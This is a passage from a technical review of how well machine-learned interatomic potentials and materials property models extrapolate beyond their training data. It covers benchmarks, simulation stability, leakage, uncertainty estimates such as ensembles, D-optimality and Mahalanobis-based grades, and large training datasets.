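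Predicting for an element left out of training is often easy because most of the models describe elements by properties such as electronegativity and row and column in the periodic table, and the missing element's properties fall among those of its neighbours. In a small dataset of about 1,200 structures made of the six metals from chromium to copper, XGBoost scored between 0.87 and 0.93 on the missing metal, compared with 0.93 on a random split. LLM-Prop, which treats each element's symbol as a separate word, was usually the worst model on a missing element, despite good accuracy on random splits.

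The models clearly failed on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, with a negative R² for hydrogen and fluorine. ALIGNN predicted formation energies that were too high for compounds containing hydrogen or oxygen, but its predictions still correlated with the true values (0.7 for hydrogen and 0.9 for oxygen), so it could roughly rank the compounds. To find the cause, the researchers trained a second model to predict the errors of the first and examined which inputs it used. Chemical composition mattered much more than the arrangement of the atoms. These elements apparently bond too differently from the rest for the models to infer their behaviour.

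### Are the held-out materials really new?

Li and colleagues then checked whether the test materials lay in regions that the training data cover. They compressed each model's representation of the materials to a two-dimensional map with UMAP, estimated the density of training points on the map, and counted a test material as covered if the density there exceeded a threshold.

| Left out of training | Database | Test materials in covered regions |
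|---|---|---|
| Elements in the fifth row | Materials Project | 93% |
| Materials with five or more elements | Materials Project | 92% |
| Magnesium | JARVIS | 76% |
| Oxygen | JARVIS | 13% |
| Hydrogen | OQMD | 13% |

The map also separated good from bad predictions within a single task. Predictions for oxygen compounds in covered regions had an R² above 0.9, while those for oxygen compounds outside them had an R² close to zero. The percentages are approximate, because a two-dimensional map loses information and the density on it predicted errors only on average. The main conclusion, that most of these tests measure interpolation, doesn't depend on the exact percentages.

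This matters for the claim by GNoME's developers that large models trained on simpler materials gain an emergent ability to make good predictions for materials with five or more elements. Li and colleagues found that the error on such materials fell steadily with more training data and was lower than the error on a random test set.

On the hard tasks, more data of the same kind barely improved the predictions or made them worse. When the researchers left fluorine compounds out of the Materials Project training data and increased the training set from 100 to 100,000 materials, ALIGNN's error on fluorine compounds only grew. For hydrogen, the error first fell and then rose. In OQMD, going from 10,000 to a million training materials multiplied the error on hydrogen compounds by five, and errors that had been centred on zero became consistent overestimates of the energy. Longer training had a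 similar effect. XGBoost's error on fluorine compounds fell for the first 20 rounds of training and then rose, while its error on familiar materials kept falling.

The added materials never contained the missing element, so these curves don't show what more varied data would do. Li and colleagues also tuned the models' settings on random splits, which may have favoured models that fit familiar materials. The journal version (2025) concludes that tests chosen by intuition lead researchers to overestimate how well models generalise and how much scaling helps.

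A split by date can be harder than a split by element or symmetry, because new entries can differ from old ones in many ways at once. Li, DeCost and colleagues (2022) trained models on the 2018 version of the Materials Project and found that accuracy could fall severely on compounds added by 2021. A split by date is also closer to how people use such models, because they apply them to materials that nobody has calculated yet.

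### Held-out property values

Someone looking for a better material usually wants an extreme value of some property. In *BOOM*, Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues (2025) therefore split their data by the value to be predicted. They used eight properties from the QM9 database of small molecules, plus the density and heat of formation of about 10,000 organic compounds. For each property, they estimated how common each value is and held out the molecules with the rarest values (10% of the molecules in QM9), which are mostly in the two tails. They used a random sample of the rest as the in-distribution test set.

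None of the 15 models did well on all ten properties. GotenNet, a graph network that uses atomic positions, had the lowest error on seven of the ten held-out sets, but its RMSE there was on average three times as high as on ordinary molecules. The table shows how many times higher the error was in the tails for GotenNet, a random forest, and ModernBERT, a language model that takes molecules written as text.

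| Property | GotenNet | ModernBERT | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-point vibrational energy | 1.2 | 2.3 | 20 |
| Heat capacity | 1.5 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Gap between electron energy levels | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Heat of formation | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| Density | 5.1 | 2.5 | 7.3 |
| Dipole moment | 6.8 | 3.8 | 4.3 |

A random forest averages the labels of training examples, so it cannot predict a value outside their range and fails any test that requires it to. In the study by Li and colleagues, however, it was the best or second-best model for compounds of hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. The two tests involve different kinds of extrapolation, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

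Zero-point energy and heat capacity grow with the size of the molecule, so a model that adds up atomic contributions can extrapolate them fairly easily. Antoniuk and colleagues suspect that the models fail on the gap and the dipole moment because their inputs contain no explicit information about the electrons. In most failures, the models identified extreme molecules as unusual but predicted values near the edge of the training range.

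Part of the increase in error would occur without any extrapolation. An imperfect model tends to predict values closer to the average than the true ones, so picking test molecules for their extreme values also selects for large errors. Adding some of the extreme molecules to the training data of Chemprop, a graph network, lowered its error on the others for seven of the eight QM9 properties, as one would expect if extrapolation was the cause. The exception was the dipole moment, which depends on the molecule's three-dimensional shape. Chemprop's input leaves out that shape, so lack of training data was probably not the main problem.

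Antoniuk and colleagues also compared three language models with and without pretraining on large collections of molecules. Pretraining cut the average error on ordinary molecules by 12 to 35% and hardly changed the average error in the tails. Testing only on ordinary molecules would therefore hide how little pretraining helped with extrapolation.

### Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy on new data?

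Researchers could choose between models without special tests if the best model on a random split were also the best on unfamiliar data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports that this is often true in image recognition. Across many models, accuracy on familiar images strongly predicted accuracy on new versions of standard test sets, satellite pictures and wildlife photographs. The relationship held for different architectures, training set sizes and training times, but was weaker for some artificially corrupted images and a set of tissue samples. Even where the ranking of the models carries over, their accuracy can be much lower on the new data.

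The evidence from atoms and molecules is mixed on whether accuracy on a random split predicts accuracy outside the training distribution. In the study by Li and colleagues, the ranking of models on random splits carried over to new crystal symmetries and predicted which models succeeded on the largest number of missing elements. The ranking did not hold for the three hardest elements, where the random forest came first or second despite having the largest error on a random split of the Materials Project. In *BOOM*, accuracy on ordinary molecules and accuracy on extreme ones had a moderate correlation of 0.47, on a scale from 0 to 1. Models that did badly on ordinary molecules also did badly on extreme ones, but doing well on ordinary molecules did not guarantee doing well on extreme ones. The relationship was not statistically significant for the dipole moment and the gap. In the 3BPA tests,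 rankings also changed between 300 K and 1200 K.

The relationship therefore seems to hold where the training data cover the region the new data come from, and to fail elsewhere. It fails most clearly in the fluorine results, where the error on new compounds rose during training while the error on familiar ones fell. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant input features can also reverse the relationship. DFT labels contain little random noise, so this is unlikely to be the main cause here. A random split can rule out bad models but can't reliably pick the best of the good ones.

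### Error feedback in simulations

All the tests so far use a fixed set of structures. In molecular dynamics, the model's predicted forces determine which structures come next. Suppose the predicted force on a hydrogen atom is wrong by 0.01 eV/Å, a typical error on familiar structures. If the error stays constant for 10 femtoseconds, it shifts the atom by about 0.005 Å, and the surrounding forces usually keep the molecule in a normal shape. An error of 1 eV/Å shifts the atom by about 0.5 Å, half the length of an O–H bond. The training data cover this new region even less, so the next error is likely to be larger. A test set taken from DFT simulations doesn't contain such structures, because the correct forces never lead there.

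*Forces are not Enough* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) made this problem widely known. The team trained nine models on four small molecules, liquid water, a small peptide and a lithium conductor, then ran simulations with each model. They counted a water simulation as unstable once the distribution of distances between atoms was far from the correct one. The table gives the results for models developed with 10,000 water structures. Each simulation was meant to last 500 picoseconds, and the correct diffusion coefficient is 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ m²/s.

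| Model | Force error (meV/Å) | Stable for (ps) | Error in diffusion (10⁻⁹ m²/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GemNet-T | 0.7 | 25 | – |
| GemNet-dT | 1.3 | 7 | – |
| DimeNet | 1.4 | 30 | – |
| NequIP | 1.5 | 500 | 0.18 |
| PaiNN | 5.1 | 12 | – |
| DeepPot-SE | 5.8 | 247 | 0.04 |
| SchNet | 9.5 | 232 | 1.90 |
| ForceNet | 10.9 | 7 | – |
| SphereNet | 16.1 | 500 | 2.23 |

The three models with the lowest force errors all became unstable within about 30 picoseconds. DeepPot-SE, with a force error eight times that of GemNet-T, gave the most accurate diffusion coefficient. SphereNet never became unstable, but its error in the diffusion coefficient was almost as large as the correct value, so stability doesn't guarantee accuracy either.

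Smaller time steps did not make GemNet-T more stable, which suggests that the fault lay in the learned surface rather than the numerical integration. Increasing the data to 90,000 structures did not help GemNet-T, GemNet-dT or DimeNet either. All the structures came from one simulation at 300 K, so the extra ones mostly repeated the existing data. In the simulations that Fu and colleagues examined closely, a local error appeared and the whole system collapsed very soon afterwards. The peptide simulation with NequIP failed when it started from a shape that was rare in the training data.

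These models are now old. Force errors can still be useful. For the lithium conductor, a solid in which atoms move slowly, most models were stable, and those with lower force errors tended to predict diffusion better.

### MLIP Arena

*MLIP Arena* (Chiang, Kreiman and colleagues) applies this approach to models released between November 2021 and April 2025, most of them foundation models. Many of its tests need no DFT labels because they check physical behaviour that any correct energy surface must have. Besides the two-atom curves mentioned earlier, the tests cover compressed and stretched crystals, simulations under extreme conditions, a chemical reaction, and several material properties. *MLIPAudit* (Wehrhan, Walewski and colleagues, 2025) introduces a similar collection of tests for organic molecules, liquids and proteins.

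Tests on crystals and on pairs of atoms gave very different results. For 1,000 crystals, most models predicted that the energy rises smoothly when the crystal expands or contracts, and the foundation model eSEN was among the best. For two atoms approaching each other, the rank correlation between distance and energy is −1 if the energy always rises. eSEN reached only −0.69, compared with −0.997 for two MACE models. The researchers suggest that errors in pair interactions cancel in a crystal, where each atom has many neighbours. The errors might not cancel in a different environment.

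The heating test simulated 120 random mixtures of materials while raising the temperature from 300 to 3,000 K within 10 picoseconds. Another 80 simulations also raised the pressure to 500 GPa. ORBv2 was the fastest model but, like many earlier models, could not complete the compression. The researchers point out that it has no built-in repulsion at short distances. MatterSim was much more stable than M3GNet, which has the same architecture, so the training must have made the difference. The score counts a step as valid if its energy is a finite number, so it doesn't measure accuracy. It also depends on speed, because each attempt had a limit of 600 seconds and steps that a slow model did not reach in time counted as invalid.

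The reaction was the burning of hydrogen, in which many bonds break and form. Each simulation heated 128 hydrogen and 64 oxygen molecules to 3,000 K and cooled them again over one nanosecond. ORB and ORBv2 ran fastest but produced almost no water. With CHGNet and M3GNet, the gas condensed into droplets early, which slowed the simulations too much for them to finish. The gas ignited within the range of real hydrogen flame temperatures, 2,380 to 3,000 K, only with the medium-sized MACE-MP and a version of EquiformerV2, and the EquiformerV2 simulation did not finish either. Accuracy on crystals did not predict which models could describe the reaction.

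Another test measured error feedback directly. To express how unfamiliar a local environment Y is, *MLIP Arena* uses the quantity

δH(Y) = −log[(1/n) Σⱼ K(Y, Xⱼ)]

where the Xⱼ are the n training environments and K is a Gaussian kernel. This is the negative logarithm of a sampling density, so a high value means few similar training examples. The researchers started simulations from structures in each model's own training data and let them run for 5 picoseconds without a thermostat, so that the total energy should have stayed constant. With models that predict forces directly, such as ORB, the structures became steadily less familiar, and the energy changed more as they did. With models that derive the forces from the energy, neither happened.

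Force errors also grew with δH, even though the test structures came from the Materials Project data on which many of the models had trained. δH has two weaknesses. It describes only the distances between atoms, so it can't detect an unfamiliar element. The researchers also computed it relative to the Materials Project data for every model in the energy test, even those that had also trained on other data.

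Models that did well on familiar kinds of material did poorly on crystals one layer thick. They had to predict whether each of 505 such crystals is stable against small distortions. The best score was 0.42 out of a perfect 1, and CHGNet, ORBv2 and ALIGNN identified none of the stable ones.

Tests without reference labels can expose a bad model but can't prove that a model is accurate, because a smooth, repulsive energy curve can still have the wrong depth. Without DFT labels, models are also harder to compare directly. A sensible evaluation would include tests with and without reference labels.

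### Leaked test data and mismatched labels

Extrapolation is also harder to test in foundation models, because their training sets are so large that a supposedly new test molecule may already be in them. *MLIP Arena* warns that many of the highest-ranked models rely on such datasets and, without safeguards, may have trained on the test structures. Researchers who fine-tune a model can control which molecules it sees at that stage, but not which ones were used in pretraining. In the functional-group benchmark, for example, the test molecules were new only relative to the fine-tuning data.

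Removing exact duplicates of test frames from the training data is not enough, since a frame from another simulation of the same molecule can reveal almost as much. Using different labels for training and testing doesn't remove the problem either. Antoniuk and colleagues pretrained Chemprop on one property of all the QM9 molecules, including the later test molecules, and then fine-tuned it on another property. This improved predictions for the test molecules when the two properties were strongly correlated and worsened them when the properties were nearly unrelated. Energies from two DFT functionals are usually strongly correlated, so training on a test molecule's energy from one functional probably gives a model an advantage when the test uses another.

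Two-atom curves are less vulnerable to leakage because good reference curves are rare. The DFT methods commonly used for crystals treat the inner electrons approximately and become inaccurate when atoms are very close, so a disagreement between model and DFT at those distances may come from errors in either one.

Mismatched reference calculations can also distort a comparison over the whole energy surface. If two functionals give forces that differ by 30 meV/Å on average, a model that reproduces the first perfectly will have an average error of 30 meV/Å in a test based on the second. A worse model trained on the second functional could easily beat it. Fitting a constant for each element, as in the zirconia study, removes differences in how the functionals set the zero of energy, but leaves differences in forces, barriers and bond stiffness. A more accurate reference method doesn't solve this,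 and it may not suit every material. Coupled-cluster theory, which includes CCSD(T), describes metals poorly. Recomputing the test labels with the training settings, as in the high-pressure comparison, avoids the problem, but models trained on different functionals then need separate sets of labels.

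## Can a model tell when it is extrapolating?

Even a well-designed test covers only the structures its designers thought of. A simulation can visit millions of others, and running a reference calculation for each would defeat the purpose of the learned potential. Users therefore want a warning signal that needs no new reference calculations. Ensemble methods compare the predictions of several models for the same structure. Distance methods need only one model and measure how far the structure lies from the training data.

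### Disagreement in an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of separately trained models whose disagreement serves as an estimate of uncertainty. For S models with predictions y₁, …, y_S and average ȳ, the usual measure is the standard deviation

σ = √[((y₁ − ȳ)² + … + (y_S − ȳ)²) / (S − 1)].

All the models have to match the training labels, so they agree near the training data. Elsewhere the labels constrain them less, so different random starting weights should lead to different predictions.

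However, the models usually share their architecture and training data, and therefore their inductive bias. Suppose ten networks all continue the Morse curve in a straight line, and their slopes at 0.9 Å differ by 0.1 eV/Å. At 0.5 Å their predictions differ by only 0.04 eV, but the error is 11 eV. Ten Gaussian processes with the same prior mean would agree even more closely far from the data. In *Fast Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Zhu, Batzner and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce this shared bias by varying the network settings within an ensemble. This increased the disagreement but did not make it a better guide to the error.

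*Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* tested four ways of making 100 models differ: resampling the training data, changing the starting weights, switching off random parts of one network, and saving one network at different stages of training. On held-out carbon structures, the models' disagreement was roughly the same size as their errors for all four methods. The researchers then stretched and compressed whole crystals. When they stretched diamond, the predicted energy levelled off instead of rising, and most of the DFT values for diamond lay more than one standard deviation from the ensemble average. Disagreement increased at first as the crystals left the training region, but more slowly than the error.

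Disagreement between networks can be a weak guide to error even on familiar kinds of molecule. Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026), in *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, trained four AIMNet2 networks on the same data and tested them on 3.76 million held-out molecules. The rank correlation between disagreement and energy error was 0.23, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that both rank the molecules in the same order. Flagging the half of the molecules with the most disagreement as unreliable was right for 57.6% of molecules. Calling every molecule reliable would have been right for 60%, but a fairer comparison is with flagging a random half, which would have been right for 50%.

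### D-optimality

In *Active Learning of Linearly Parametrized Interatomic Potentials*, Podryabinkin and Shapeev (2016) introduced a distance method based on D-optimality, a statistical criterion. The method is easiest to explain for a linear potential, which is a weighted sum of m descriptor entries.

Each training environment is then a list of m numbers, or a vector. An algorithm called MaxVol looks for the m training environments whose vectors span the largest volume, which is the absolute value of their determinant. It starts with any m independent vectors and swaps in others as long as the volume grows. The result is the active set A₁, …, A_m. Solving a set of linear equations then expresses any new environment B in terms of the active set:

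B = c₁A₁ + c₂A₂ + … + c_mA_m

The extrapolation grade γ is the largest of the absolute values |c₁|, …, |c_m|. A grade above 1 counts as extrapolation.

Take two descriptor entries and the active set (2, 0) and (0, 1), which spans an area of 2. The new environment (1, 1.5) equals 0.5 × (2, 0) + 1.5 × (0, 1), so its grade is 1.5. If it replaced (0, 1) in the active set, the area would grow by the same factor, from 2 to 3. A coefficient above 1 therefore means that the new environment reaches beyond the volume that the training data span. Because the potential is linear, the coefficients also relate the predicted energies:

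V(new) = 0.5 V(A₁) + 1.5 V(A₂)

A 10 meV error in the prediction for A₂ becomes a 15 meV error for the new environment. When all coefficients are between −1 and 1, the model never amplifies the error from any single active environment.

The grade depends only on geometry, so it can be computed without reference energies. But the region with grades up to 1 is a box centred on the origin, and parts of it may be far from any training data. In the example, (−2, −1) has coefficients −1 and −1 and counts as interpolation, although both active environments lie on the other side of the origin.

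*Accelerating high-throughput searches for new alloys with active learning of interatomic potentials* (2018) extended the criterion to non-linear models. One way to do this is to replace the descriptor entries with the derivatives of the energy with respect to the model's parameters. In *Active learning strategies for atomic cluster expansion models* (2022), Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and colleagues compared this version with the simpler linear grade on copper and found that the two divided the structures almost identically.

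They also compared D-optimality with an ensemble. They trained on structures with energies up to 1 eV above copper's most stable crystal, then tested on a far more varied set that included atoms pulled nearly apart. Both methods flagged every structure with a large error, along with some whose errors were small. Errors stayed reasonably small up to grades of about 10, so a grade slightly above 1 need not be a reason to stop. Disagreement between an ensemble's forces also can't reveal that a perfectly symmetric crystal is unfamiliar, because symmetry makes every force zero in every model.

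### The Mahalanobis distance

Besides the spread of each feature, the Mahalanobis distance takes account of correlations between features. Suppose an environment has two features, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the two usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. The covariance matrix and its inverse are

C = [1, 0.9; 0.9, 1] and C⁻¹ = (1/0.19) × [1, −0.9; −0.9, 1],

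where a semicolon separates the rows. For a point (a, b), the squared distance is therefore

D² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19.

The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both at a Euclidean distance of 1.41 from the centre, but their Mahalanobis distances are √(0.2/0.19) = 1.03 and √(3.8/0.19) = 4.47. Both values of (1, −1) are ordinary on their own, but the combination is rare in the training data, so checking each feature separately would miss it.

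Grasselli and colleagues show that many formulas for uncertainty, including those for linear regression, Gaussian processes and the last layer of a neural network, have this form with different features. The formulas hardly depend on the training labels, so like a sampling density, they indicate where data are scarce but not where the energy surface is rough. They also need calibration, because a distance of 4.47 does not convert to a fixed value in eV/Å.

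### A grade built into a foundation model

In October 2026, Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz introduced a calibrated version called CALM (calibrated Mahalanobis) for the GRACE family of foundation models, in *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials*.

For each atom, a two-layer GRACE model computes 7,194 numbers that don't change when the structure rotates. The researchers scale this list to length 1, then compress it to 128 numbers with a fixed random matrix, which roughly preserves distances. They append the logarithms of three lengths that the scaling removed, one for the whole list and one for each layer's part of it. They sort the training atoms of each element into clusters. A new atom goes to the nearest cluster of its element, and its grade is

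γ = D / θ

where D is its Mahalanobis distance from that cluster. The threshold θ is the median distance of the cluster's training atoms plus three times a robust estimate of their standard deviation. For a bell-shaped cloud with two features, θ is about 3.2, so the two points above would have grades of 0.3 and 1.4. In the GRACE foundation models, 2 to 5% of the training atoms have a grade above 1.

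The first test varied the distance between neighbouring atoms from 1.5 to 6 Å in crystals of aluminium, copper, iron, silicon, titanium and tungsten. To pass, the grade had to exceed 1 under both strong compression and strong stretching, and it did for all six crystals. An ensemble of three GRACE models also passed, with disagreement at least 49 times its normal level.

The second test measured how well each signal ranks atoms by force error. The three models were trained on 30,000 structures from OMat24, a large dataset of inorganic materials. The test sets were about 28,000 held-out OMat24 structures and 27,000 from SMAX, which served as out-of-distribution data. The table gives rank correlations after averaging each atom's signal with those of its neighbours, since the force on an atom also depends on its neighbours' environments.

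| Signal | OMat24 | SMAX |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of three models | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| CALM, normalised features | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| CALM, unnormalised features | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| CALM, last hidden layer | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| D-optimality, normalised features, by cluster | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| D-optimality, last hidden layer | 0.14 | 0.51 |

The ensemble was clearly the best. Without averaging, its correlations rose to 0.72 and 0.85, while CALM's fell to 0.38 and 0.54. Part of the ensemble's lead may come from scale, because its signal is a spread of forces, and both the spread and the error tend to be large where forces are large. This may also help explain why the ensemble did so much better here than in the test by Mehdi and colleagues, who ranked whole molecules by energy error.

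The choice of features mattered more than the choice between CALM and D-optimality. Clustering the training data helped both methods, because a single region around all the data can include large gaps between clusters.

In a separate test of new compositions, the researchers trained a small model on random alloys of molybdenum with up to 25% tungsten. The two metals have nearly the same crystal spacing, so adding tungsten mainly changes the chemistry. The average grade of the tungsten atoms passed 1 when tungsten made up 37.5% of their nearest neighbours. The energy error rose above its training level once the alloy contained more than 30% tungsten.

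### Two ways for the features to fail

The unnormalised features had slightly higher correlations than the normalised ones but missed the stretching of all six crystals, so a good correlation on a test set is not enough to validate a warning signal. As neighbours move beyond the cutoff, the entries of the list shrink towards zero. The lengths of the training lists span many orders of magnitude, so the fitted cloud is extremely broad and includes the origin. In one dimension, if a feature has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 100, an atom with no neighbours has a value of 0, which is only one standard deviation from the mean. The appended logarithms solve this because the logarithm of a length tends to minus infinity as the length tends to zero.

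The last hidden layer fails in a different way, through feature collapse: the network maps different environments to the same point. This layer has 65 features, but the network computes them all from 17 numbers. Once rotations are removed, the positions of N neighbours around an atom have 3N − 3 independent coordinates. Seven neighbours have 18, so 17 numbers are too few to describe every arrangement.

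To show that this happens, the researchers took an atom with 50 neighbours and used an optimiser to search for a different arrangement with the same features. They found pairs whose features differed by about one part in a billion, although the atoms were typically 5.9 Å from their counterparts even after the best possible alignment. If one arrangement is in the training data, a distance computed from these features can't reveal that the other is new. With six neighbours, which have only 15 coordinates, the search found no pair that matched nearly as closely. The researchers also failed to match the features of every atom in the structure at once, so the other atoms' features may still reveal that the structure is new.

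### From a distance to an expected error

Users also need to know how large the error is likely to be, which a distance alone doesn't measure. In *LTAU-FF*, Vita, Zhou and colleagues (2024) estimate it from the errors on similar training atoms. During training, they record the force error on every atom after each pass through the data. For a new atom, they find the ten nearest training atoms in the network's feature space and average their recorded errors. On 3BPA at 300 K, this gave better-calibrated confidence intervals than an ensemble of ten models. At 600 and 1200 K the estimates became less accurate, as one would expect when the nearest training atoms are no longer close.

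Mehdi and colleagues instead trained a small classifier on the internal features of AIMNet2 to predict whether a molecule's energy error is above or below 1.64 kcal/mol, the median training error. The classifier was right for 71.6% of the held-out molecules. It assigned a probability of at least 0.9 to its prediction for 24% of them, and was right for 93.2% of these. Among these high-confidence cases, AIMNet2's average error was 0.7 kcal/mol for molecules predicted to be below the threshold and 10.2 kcal/mol for those predicted to be above it.

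But the classifier is a learned model, so it also has to extrapolate. The researchers say it works less well on chemistry absent from the training data, and they leave a proper out-of-distribution test to future work.

### Stopping a simulation and choosing new data

The simplest use of a signal is to stop a simulation when the signal passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more large errors but causes more unnecessary stops. Zhu and colleagues examined this trade-off on 3BPA at 1200 K, using NequIP networks trained on 100 structures from 300 K. A Gaussian mixture fitted to the features of a single network worked about as well as an ensemble of ten networks. With every method, it was hard to catch nearly all large errors without setting the threshold so low that most of the structures would need a DFT calculation.

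A signal can also filter results after a calculation. On a benchmark of new crystals, discarding the 20% with a CALM grade above 1 reduced the average error in formation energy only from 17.7 to 16.3 meV per atom. Most of the crystals in the benchmark were close to the training data, so there was little extrapolation to remove.

Active learning uses the signal to choose new reference calculations. A simulation runs with the current model, and the program collects structures whose grade exceeds a threshold. Researchers compute the energies and forces of these structures with DFT, add them to the training set, retrain the model and continue the simulation. Some earlier schemes ran a reference calculation at fixed intervals, for example every 30 steps. Podryabinkin and Shapeev point out that with an extrapolation grade, a well-trained potential rarely needs a new reference calculation. *The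 MLIP package* (2020) provides software for this procedure. *Small-Cell-Based Fast Active Learning of Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) notes that grading each local environment is more sensitive than grading the whole structure.

Ordinary simulations reach unfamiliar structures slowly. The CALM grade changes smoothly as the atoms move within a cluster, so its slope can serve as an extra force that pushes the simulation towards higher grades. A test on aluminium used a large foundation model in place of DFT. It started from 50 structures at 300 and 500 K and added 200 more, either from ordinary simulations or from simulations biased by this extra force. The biased data reduced the force error at 1100 K from 13.7 to 8.7 meV/Å and the error on liquid aluminium from 37.9 to 18.4 meV/Å. Below about 700 K, the ordinary data gave slightly better results.

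For silicon, the biased data cut the error on the liquid from 687 to 258 meV/Å. Near room temperature, however, the new model was less accurate than the one trained on only the original 50 structures. The bias had driven the simulations into strong compression, so most of the new data came from squeezed crystals, which were unfamiliar to the model but not useful for improving its accuracy near room temperature.

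Mehdi and colleagues compared their classifier with an ensemble as signals for choosing molecules from a pool of 20 million. After two rounds of a million molecules each, the energy RMSE fell by 0.53 kcal/mol with the classifier and by 0.21 kcal/mol with the ensemble, which had started from a lower error. They call the result suggestive because they ran each method only once and for just two rounds, did not compare either with random selection, and retrained four models per round for the ensemble but only one for the classifier.

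### What the signals cost

Ensembles are expensive because every prediction requires every model. Vita and colleagues report that practical applications have needed about 5 to 30 models.

| Method | Preparation | Extra cost in use |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of S models | train S models | S times the cost of one model |
| Ensemble saved during one training run | train one model | S times the cost of one model |
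| D-optimality | select an active set | about m² multiplications per atom |
| CALM | three passes over the training data or a sample | at most about 6% |
| Nearest training atoms (Vita and colleagues) | record errors during training | 100 to 1,000 times cheaper than a typical ensemble |
| Classifier (Mehdi and colleagues) | train a small network on labelled molecules | under 1% |

In the models that Lysogorskiy and colleagues used in 2022, m is typically about 1,000 per element for D-optimality, so the calculation takes about a million multiplications per atom. The biased simulations also require the slope of the CALM grade, and computing it raises the overhead to about 30% for one- and two-layer models and 77% for a three-layer model.

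### No guaranteed bound on the error

Conformal prediction comes closest to a guarantee. Suppose a developer sets aside 999 structures with known energies, divides each error by the model's uncertainty estimate, and sorts the ratios. If the 900th smallest ratio is 3, the developer gives every new prediction a range of plus or minus three times its uncertainty estimate. This range has at least a 90% probability of containing the reference energy. *Robust and scalable uncertainty estimation with conformal prediction for machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2022) applies the method to neural-network potentials and notes that the ranges may be needlessly wide if the original uncertainty estimate is poor.

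The guarantee requires the new structure to be exchangeable with the 999 others, as it would be if all of them came independently from one distribution. It therefore doesn't hold when the model extrapolates to structures from a different distribution. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that the ranges can then miss the true value more often than promised. *Risk-Controlled DFT Selection for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2026) uses a related method to decide when to run DFT, and its guarantee also requires exchangeable molecules.

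A better warning signal can't remove this limit without further assumptions. Many energy surfaces match the same training data but differ elsewhere. The trained model and its warning signal would be the same for all of them, but the model's error would differ. Bounding that error would require extra knowledge about the true surface, such as a maximum for how sharply it can bend.

Large errors below the threshold also occur in practice. With the GRACE model trained on 30,000 structures, 30% of the SMAX atoms with a CALM grade of at most 1 had force errors above 0.5 eV/Å, compared with 69% of those with higher grades. A released GRACE model trained on much more of OMat24 separated the two groups better, with an average force error on SMAX of 0.12 eV/Å below the threshold and 8.4 eV/Å above it.

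Local signals, like local models, also ignore anything beyond the model's range. Two atoms whose surroundings differ only beyond that range get the same score, even if the forces on them differ.

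## Does more and broader training data solve the problem?

Active learning fills the gaps in the training data that a simulation happens to reach. A more ambitious remedy is to fill as many gaps as possible in advance. If a learned potential fails where its training data are sparse, a model trained on a dataset that covers most of chemistry should rarely have to extrapolate.

Locality makes broadening the training data a more plausible solution. The model has to learn local environments, and Creed and colleagues point out that crystals and disordered solids share many of them. MACE-MP-0, trained on crystals near equilibrium, can run stable simulations of liquids and interfaces. Models trained on small molecules and clusters, such as MACE-OFF, have worked for bulk liquids. The number of distinct environments may therefore be far smaller than the number of possible materials.

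### From relaxed crystals to shaken ones

The older open datasets of materials consist mostly of relaxations. Barroso-Luque, Shuaibi and colleagues (2026), in *Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models*, describe a dataset designed to include structures away from equilibrium. OMat24 contains 118 million structures with DFT energies, forces and stresses. The researchers generated all of them by disturbing relaxed crystals in three ways. The crystals came from Alexandria, a database of about 4.5 million materials.

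- **Rattling.** They shifted the atoms at random, with a standard deviation of 0.5 Å in position, and also deformed the crystal by a few percent. From 500 such candidates they kept five, favouring low energies as a simulation at 300, 500 or 1000 K would.
- **Short simulations.** They ran 50 steps of molecular dynamics with DFT forces at 1000 or 3000 K, which covers 100 femtoseconds.
- **Rattled relaxations.** They shifted the atoms by a smaller amount, let the crystal relax again, and kept every structure on the way down.

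An EquiformerV2 model supplied the energies for choosing among the rattled candidates. It was trained on relaxations, so it probably underestimated high energies and let through more strongly distorted structures than the nominal temperatures imply, which is hardly a drawback for this purpose.

The molecular counterpart is OMol25, a dataset of more than 140 million calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms, covering 83 elements and charges from −10 to +10 (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025, *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models*). The calculations took 6.6 billion processor-core hours. The researchers used at least 14 methods to produce the structures. For example, they cut pockets out of proteins and simulated them, assembled metal complexes from random sets of molecules, and pulled clusters of solvent molecules apart. To sample reactions, they pushed atoms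 together or apart with an artificial force until bonds formed or broke. They also ran simulations with early models trained on part of the data, partly to find places where those models went wrong.

Both datasets still have gaps. OMat24 has no surfaces, point defects or transition states, and OMol25 has no elements heavier than bismuth.

### Less softening, until fine-tuning

Deng and colleagues had traced softening to training sets full of relaxations, and OMat24 allows a direct test of that explanation. Barroso-Luque and colleagues measured softening in energies, forces and vibrations. For energies, they subtracted the DFT value per atom from the predicted value per atom. For forces, they used Deng and colleagues' softening scale, and for vibrations, they divided the highest predicted frequency by the highest DFT frequency. They ran the energy and force tests on the high-temperature structures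 from Deng and colleagues' study, and the vibration test on about 10,000 materials.

The comparison covers three groups of models that differ in their training data. The first group was trained only on MPtrj, a set of relaxations from the Materials Project, and the second only on OMat24. The third, labelled OAM, was trained on OMat24 and then on relaxations from MPtrj and from a 10-million-structure subset of Alexandria.

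Models trained only on OMat24 were less soft in all three quantities for every architecture tested. The OAM versions of eSEN and EquiformerV2 had almost no softening in energies and forces. A MACE model trained on both sets of relaxations, without OMat24, was also less soft than one trained on MPtrj alone, but by a smaller margin.

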